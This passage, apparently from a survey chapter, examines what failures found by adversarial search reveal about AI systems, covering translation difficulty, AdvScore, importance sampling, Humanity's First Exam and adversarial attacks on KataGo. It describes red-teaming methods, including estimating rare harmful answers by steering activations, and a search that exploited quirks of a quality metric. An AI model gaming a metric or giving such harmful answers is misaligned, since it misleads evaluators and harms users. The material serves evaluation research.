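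| Ten hardest topics for | Average rank for Gemini | Average rank for Gemma | Average rank for Google Translate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 5.5 | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma | 48.4 | 5.5 | 47.3 |
| Google Translate | 16.8 | 20.9 | 5.5 |

With about 3,200 topics, ten chosen at random would have an average rank of around 1,600, so the overlap is very strong. It is weakest for the topics that are hard for Gemma, possibly because Gemma, a smaller model than Gemini, also fails on some topics that the other two systems can handle. An average rank can hide wide variation. An average of 48 could come from ten topics that all rank near 48, or from nine near 5 and one near 435.

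The table doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the search found "intrinsically hard content". All three systems come from Google, and a Gemini model rated every translation. If that model scores translations of legal texts too low, legal topics will rank high in difficulty for all three systems. A better test would include systems from other companies and ratings by human translators.

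The same comparison between target languages also counts against purely intrinsic difficulty.

| Ten hardest topics into | Average rank for Czech | Average rank for Chinese | Average rank for German | Average rank for Ukrainian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 5.5 | 82.5 | 47.4 | 55.9 |
| Chinese | 190.3 | 5.5 | 313.7 | 100.0 |
| German | 136.3 | 345.4 | 5.5 | 108.8 |
| Ukrainian | 20.5 | 37.6 | 63.5 | 5.5 |

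Difficulty depends on both the target language and the English text. The ten hardest topics for German have an average rank of 345 for Chinese, which is much lower on the list but still in roughly the hardest tenth. Xu and colleagues point out that hard topics transfer between related languages such as Czech and Ukrainian, but this is only partly true. The hardest topics for Ukrainian have an average rank of 20.5 for Czech, but the hardest for Czech have an average rank of 55.9 for Ukrainian. That is weaker transfer than from Ukrainian to Chinese, where the average rank is 37.6.

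Two systems can also fail on the same texts in different ways. When Gemini and Gemma translated the same difficult passages into Ukrainian, mistakes that changed or dropped part of the meaning made up 53.7% of Gemini's errors and 37.6% of Gemma's. Gemma made more errors in terminology and fluency.

### Searching on one metric

The bias term in the sum is harder to remove than luck, because it affects every new sample in the same way. For instance, if a metric penalizes correct translations of court names, new passages about courts will get low scores too.

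Xu and colleagues tested for this with a second metric, MetricX, a model trained to predict translation quality. They ran the search guided by MetricX, by the original Gemini judge, and by the average of the two. The table shows the difficulty of the topics found after 2,000 and 20,000 samples.

| Guide for the search | Difficulty by MetricX | Difficulty by the Gemini judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX | 17.3 → 20.1 | 6.5 → 5.7 |
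| Gemini judge | 11.9 → 12.7 | 16.6 → 23.6 |
| Average of both | 14.1 → 15.3 | 12.2 → 18.0 |

When MetricX guided the search, the topics it found became harder by that metric but slightly easier by the Gemini judge's scores. Xu and colleagues see this as a clear sign that the search exploited quirks of MetricX.

How serious the effect was depends on the scores before the search, which the paper gives inconsistently. A table caption gives 3.56 for MetricX and 8.03 for the Gemini judge, but the text says MetricX started at 8.03. If the caption is right, the search on MetricX ended with topics that were easier than the starting ones by the Gemini judge's scores. If the caption swaps the two numbers, those topics were harder than the starting ones by both metrics. Either way, the search guided by the Gemini judge raised the MetricX score to 12.7, so the topics it found were harder by MetricX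 too.

Averaging the two metrics gave a more balanced result, reaching about three quarters of the highest score on each. It isn't clearly better than using the Gemini judge alone, though, because it gained 2.6 points on MetricX but lost 5.6 on the Gemini judge, and the two scales may not be comparable.

The other remedy is to use one metric to guide the search and stop when the second no longer improves. In the search guided by MetricX, the Gemini score was highest at the first checkpoint, so this rule would have stopped the search early and limited the decline in that score. In the search guided by the Gemini judge, MetricX levelled off after 6,000 samples, and the remaining 14,000 raised the Gemini score only from 23.2 to 23.6, so the rule would mainly have saved money. Neither remedy can detect a bias that both metrics share.

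### Measuring difficulty against people

Another way to check whether difficulty is specific to models is to give the questions to people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore, which is high when skilled people can answer a question and skilled models can't. They fit the two-parameter item response model described earlier to the answers of people and models together. Each question then gets the score

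AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. The method represents the skilled members of each group by the average ability of those above the group's mean. The term δ measures how much the chance of success varies among the most able people, and is meant to penalise ambiguous questions. The bonus κ rewards questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. For a question with positive discrimination a, κ simplifies to 1 − e^(−a).

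| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

All four datasets were meant to be hard for models, but the skilled models did better than the skilled people on FM2 and Bamboogle. Bamboogle's questions require two steps, such as working out which US state is second largest by area and then naming its capital. Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe's score was the highest at first but then fell sharply, and the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022.

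The main advantage of this approach is that a wrong answer key doesn't produce a high score, because skilled people fail the question as well. The penalty for ambiguity is less convincing. If a question is so unclear that ability makes no difference, *a* is close to zero and everyone's estimated chance of success is close to one half. Experts' chances therefore barely vary, so δ is also close to zero and the penalty disappears. The question still gets a low score, but only because μ is close to zero.

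AdvQA ranks first partly because Sung and colleagues made the dataset and used AdvScore to reward its question writers. The results also depend on who takes the test, and here it was mostly online workers and quiz teams. Almost none of them could answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so that exam would get a low or negative AdvScore even if specialists in each field did better than every model.

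### When a fair ranking is not needed

A test made by searching or filtering for hard instances doesn't have to rank models fairly if it is used only to find weaknesses in the model it targets. A developer who wants to fix a translation system needs to know where it fails, whether or not a competitor's system fails there too.

A developer who measures improvement on questions found by such a search has to allow for regression to the mean. Suppose the search collects 100 questions that a model failed once, and that the model always fails 50 of them and has an even chance on the rest. If the developer changes nothing and runs the test again, the score rises from 0 to about 25%. To avoid mistaking this rise for progress, the developer can rerun the old version alongside the new one on the same questions.

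The reply isn't enough when someone uses the test to compare models, whether for a leaderboard or to choose which one to buy. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not using the models that served as adversaries to measure a dataset's difficulty. An adversary from outside the comparison can still make it unfair if it is more closely related to one of the compared models than to the others.

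An evaluator can also search against each model equally. Suppose model A fails 20% of questions and model B fails 10%, independently of each other. On 100 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B about 90%. On 100 questions that B failed, B scores 0% and A about 80%. If the evaluator combines the two sets, A scores about 40% and B about 45%. The combined set ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from ten percentage points to about five.

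Hard questions can also rank models well if the models' scores still differ enough. Xu and colleagues found that their difficult passages separated translation systems better than randomly chosen passages did, and produced a ranking closer to the one from the whole test set. Their search averaged difficulty across all three systems, so it didn't single one out. The scores also stayed well above the bottom of the scale, whereas on MNLI the strongest filters had pushed every model's accuracy close to chance.

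## What a found failure shows about capability

A failure that a search finds can support at least four different claims, which the table lists roughly in order of strength.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system fails on this instance | The model got this riddle wrong | A correct answer key and a record of the set-up |
| It fails on this kind of instance | The model gets altered versions of famous riddles wrong | New riddles of this kind, and similar ones without the suspected cause |
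| It fails at a given rate in use | The model gets 0.6% of its users' questions wrong | The mix of questions that users ask, and each question's chance of being in the test |
| It cannot do the task | The model can't solve riddles | Serious attempts to help it succeed, or a proof |

A search supplies the first claim directly, provided that the item isn't broken. The other three need evidence that the search doesn't collect.

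### Stating the missing assumptions

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with intelligence tests. In the approach they call argument-based validity, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. Validity belongs to a particular conclusion that somebody draws from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning and write it as

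M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a list of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion. An evaluator states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it requires, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to fit.

The most basic conclusion to draw from a test score is that the model will do about as well on new questions from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this conclusion: the test questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A searched set breaks the first two because the search uses the model's mistakes to choose each question. Adding questions doesn't help, since even 10,000 searched questions would only give a more precise estimate of how the model does on questions chosen this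 way.

Absolute scores can drop on a new test set even when nobody has searched for hard instances. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet's test set by the original method. Classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability a test claims to measure. It matters once someone says which ability that is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that language model research should return to an account by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. In their account, a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other things, and a test is valid if its scores correlate with other measurements as the network predicts.

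A single discovered failure supports a narrow claim more easily than a broad one. The argument-based approach is enough to support the claim that a model fails altered riddles, because that claim needs no theory of reasoning. The claim that the model can't reason does need such a theory, and current benchmarks offer little help with it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings agreed about as well between benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks for the same capability. The labels may therefore not stand for separate abilities.

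A failure found by search may reflect the target model's size rather than a weakness specific to that model. Similarly, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the usual statistical models of ability often extract a "capability" that is mostly a proxy for size. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences capabilities, capabilities influence scores, and measurement error accounts for the rest. This model predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than a method based on size trends.

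### From one instance to a kind

Suppose a search finds that a model gives the usual answer to a famous riddle even though a key detail has changed. The familiar wording could be the cause, or the altered riddle could be harder. An evaluator can separate these explanations by writing many new riddles, each in four versions.

| | Famous wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original detail | 2% | 4% |
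| Altered detail | 60% | 6% |

Altering a riddle raises the error rate only when the wording is famous, so the model is probably recalling an answer instead of reading the question. If the altered riddles were simply harder, the error rate would also have jumped for those without famous wording. The evaluator has to write the riddles before seeing the model's answers and keep all of them, including those the model gets right.

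*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends similarly checking, for every benchmark, whether failures correlate with something the test was not meant to measure. This check is more urgent for items found by automated search, because the search will select for any such factor that raises the difficulty score.

Even a narrow kind of instance can matter. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a customer-service chatbot that promised an Air Canada passenger a discount the airline didn't offer. A Canadian court held the airline liable. General tests of rule-following or common sense would hardly have predicted this failure. Saxon and colleagues suggest that the airline write down its policy and have a language model play difficult customers who try to get the chatbot to break it. The airline can then retest the resulting claim, that the chatbot promises discounts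 against policy, after each repair.

### Recovering a failure rate

Suppose that 1% of the questions people ask a model are about law, and a search has found that the model is weak on law. An evaluator draws 500 legal questions and 500 others at random from real use. The model fails 200 of the legal questions and one of the others, so its failure rate on the test is 20.1%. Its failure rate in real use is only about 0.6%, because legal questions make up half of the test but only 1% of what people ask.

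*Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ c(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here c(x_i) is 1 if the model fails question x_i and 0 otherwise, p(x_i) is the probability of that question in use, and q(x_i) is its probability in the test. A legal question has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and any other question a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimate is

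(200 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.598%

One more failure on a legal question would raise the estimated failure rate to 0.600%, while one more on an ordinary question would raise it to 0.796%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the ordinary questions, which a search would have ignored.

The method works only if every question that could cause a failure in use has some chance of being in the test. If the evaluator had tested only 1,000 legal questions, 400 failures with a weight of 0.01 each would give a failure rate of 0.4%, which leaves out every failure on other subjects. With an evolutionary search, there is also no way to know the probability q that it produces a given instance. The practical solution is to use the search to learn where failures are common and then draw a new sample with known probabilities.

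In an early example, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) searched for failures in two simulated agents, one driving a car and one controlling a humanoid body that had to stay standing. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken longer than training the agent. The researchers instead trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier versions of each agent, which had failed more often. This assumes that the final version fails in related ways.

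The table shows how many episodes each method needed for its estimates to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Goal | Random testing | Guided testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find one crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guidance cut the testing needed to find a fall by a factor of about 3,100, but cut the testing needed to estimate how often falls happen by a factor of only 34. Estimating a rate requires the tester to sample every weak spot, while finding a failure requires only one. If the network overlooks a weak spot, the estimate will often be too low.

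Uesato and colleagues also proved that the most precise estimate comes from sampling each instance in proportion to its frequency in use times the square root of its chance of failure. In the legal example, about one in eight sampled questions would be a legal question, rather than one in two.

Later work applied these ideas to language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question. They altered the model's internal activity to make such answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model.

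A rare answer is more likely to appear at least once as the number of tries grows. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests on a single try, but to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for others.

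Extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of record floods and heatwaves, offers a way to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability p that each query makes a model misbehave. For the value of p that one query in n exceeds, they assumed that

log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

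and fitted a and b to the ten riskiest queries. In this formula, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, and for 100,000 it is 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the system receives in use, so it can't start from a set found by search. The ten riskiest queries in such a set are the worst of a much larger number that the searcher considered.

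### Whether the system can't or merely didn't

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a knowledgeable student who fails an exam out of anxiety and an ignorant one who passes by cheating. It argues that researchers apply the distinction unevenly to language models, because they readily doubt that a success shows competence but seldom doubt that a failure shows its absence.

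Some failures have little to do with the ability being tested. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), models often miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) makes a similar point about grammar.

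People can use this distinction to excuse any failure, so anyone who proposes an obstacle should remove it and test again. If a model counts letters correctly when they are separated by spaces, the grouping of letters into chunks probably caused the error, but if it still miscounts, that explanation is wrong.

The simplest way to test whether a failure shows a lack of capability is to retry the task. At 95% confidence, a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to 26%, and ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. *Measuring what Matters* cites experiments in which the best results came from answers the model rarely gave, which showed that the model could solve the tasks but was unlikely to.

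A larger budget or different software can also turn failure into success, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős and ARC-AGI-3. A searcher that had tested only the weaker set-ups would have found many failures that were weak evidence of the model's limits.

Failure by every available model is stronger evidence, though still not proof. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the Fragile Families Challenge, a case from sociology in which teams submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as teenagers' school grades from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent's lay-off. These scores show that life outcomes are unpredictable only if the models were varied enough and had enough data, and if the survey measured the things that matter.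 Language models may likewise all fail because they share a training method or lack the same information.

Occasionally somebody can prove that success is impossible, as with the bounds for Best-Fit. For language models, such proofs usually depend on how the test is set up. Moving a tower of 20 discs in the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that can write only 100,000 words can't list them all, though it could write a ten-line program that does.

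### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to find out whether models fail easy questions because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. The way they chose the questions affects what the results can show.

They first wrote 321 "seed" prompts that were easy to explain, easy for a person to solve, and embarrassing for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models had to fail each seed at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, the order of clauses or details of an image, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. This gave 315 families of five prompts.

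Four people tried each seed without tools. Kelly and colleagues dropped the 64 families whose seeds fewer than three of the four solved. An audit for ambiguous prompts, wrong answer keys and other faults then removed 115 of the remaining 251. They cut each of the 136 families left to four prompts.

Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is C(c, 4)/15, where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c right answers. The chance that at least one of the four is right is 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/15. With five right answers, these chances are 33% and 100%. For a family of four prompts, the every-time score is the product of the prompts' every-time scores, and the at-least-once score is the chance that at least one of the sixteen drawn answers is right.

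| Model | Single try | Family at least once | Family every time | Every time, mathematics and algorithms | Every time, vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
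| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the models solve almost every family at least once. One success per family is too lenient a standard to support that conclusion. A model that always solves one prompt in a family and never solves the other three gets full marks. On counting questions with five plausible answers, a random guesser also has a 97% chance of at least one success in sixteen tries.

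GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeds at least once in four tries on 97.9% of prompts and every time on 97.5%, so its result on a given prompt rarely changes between tries, and retrying hardly helps. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall in the every-time score came from prompts that a model failed six times out of six.

A model's failure on one prompt is also weak evidence that it will fail similar prompts in the same family. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the every-time score of 80.5% is barely higher than the 77.4% expected if prompts in the same family failed independently. Errors therefore cluster on individual prompts much more than on families. In one spatial family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11. The family's description doesn't identify what makes that variant hard.

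Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A language model classified the errors, and a second one agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. The share is high partly because 58% of the prompts include an image. The two weakest of the 18 models also produced about a third of the wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra was about as reliable on vision as on reasoning and language.

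Vision failures are better evidence of a real weakness when they persist despite longer reasoning. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its every-time score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Longer reasoning prevents most calculation errors but does little to correct misread images.

Each prompt was included only after at least one model had failed it, so these percentages are not error rates for easy questions in general. If only one easy question in ten had passed that filter and GPT-6.2 Astra always answered the other nine correctly, its 2.2% error rate on the test would correspond to 0.2% overall. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the filter, but point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had collected the prompts and that seeds and variants were about equally hard. The release dates are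 reassuring about bias against particular models, but the similar difficulty of seeds and variants is not, since the variants were filtered too.

The filter may also affect the ranking. It used three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, whose newer models then ranked first and second. If new models share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the prompts could be slightly easier for OpenAI's.

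People might not meet the standard of answering correctly every time either. They got 90.8% of the final seeds right, and at that rate, with independent errors, a person would answer all sixteen prompts correctly about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it a form of anthropocentric bias to hold models to standards that people would not meet. It is still reasonable to demand more consistency from a machine that answers millions of people, but this demand is about reliability rather than how the machine's ability compares with a person's.

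### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The new program won 97.3% of its games against KataGo playing at that strength, but it lost to human amateurs.

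It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

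The weakness also proved hard to remove. KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers. One used a larger, oblong ring to win 56% of games against a KataGo version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched heavily before each move. Using a different type of neural network didn't help either, since an attacker won 78% of games against the replacement.

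One reading is that KataGo never learned to tell whether a ring of stones is safe, which amateurs can do, and that its record against people hid this. The attack also worked against several other Go programs, and new versions of it still worked after training aimed specifically at rings, which suggests that the failure was not a fluke in one network.

The other reading is that KataGo plays superb Go but has a blind spot in positions that rarely occur unless an opponent aims for them. It still defeats the amateurs who can defeat its attacker. More search also reduced KataGo's losses to the original attacker, from 97.3% of games to 72% at ten million search steps per move.

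These readings mostly answer different questions. There is strong evidence that KataGo fails on a particular kind of position, because people can describe the kind, produce new examples and win with them. We can infer almost nothing from this evidence about how often KataGo fails in ordinary games, and it doesn't refute the claim that KataGo can play Go. But anyone who needs a program that no weak player can beat should give the first reading more weight, since an opponent who knows the trick can use it every time.

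### When a search finds nothing

If n random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without a crash. Short random tests can easily mislead. When Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of the humanoid at random, 36 never fell, so the test couldn't show which of the 36 was most reliable.

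A directed search that finds nothing gives no such bound, because it doesn't draw its instances at random. The result holds only for the searcher, budget and space used, and a different searcher may succeed. Tseng and colleagues hardened a version of KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attacker and defender training. One new attacker, after 1,401 GPU-days of computation, won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps per move. An attacker from the nine rounds won 42% against the same defender even when the defender used 65,536 steps. Some versions from earlier rounds had also looked robust, apparently only because the attackers trained against them got stuck.

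Rerunning old failures is weaker still. Uesato and colleagues restarted the humanoid from the positions in which it had fallen during training. In one case this found no falls, because the humanoid had learned to handle those positions without becoming safe in general.

To judge a failed search, an evaluator needs to know how likely the searcher was to find a weakness if there was one. The evaluator can estimate this by planting known weaknesses in copies of the target and counting how many the searcher finds. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the target has a serious weakness. If the searcher finds 80% of such weaknesses, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 17%. If the searcher finds 10% of them, the chance falls only to 47%. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so the real reduction is probably smaller.
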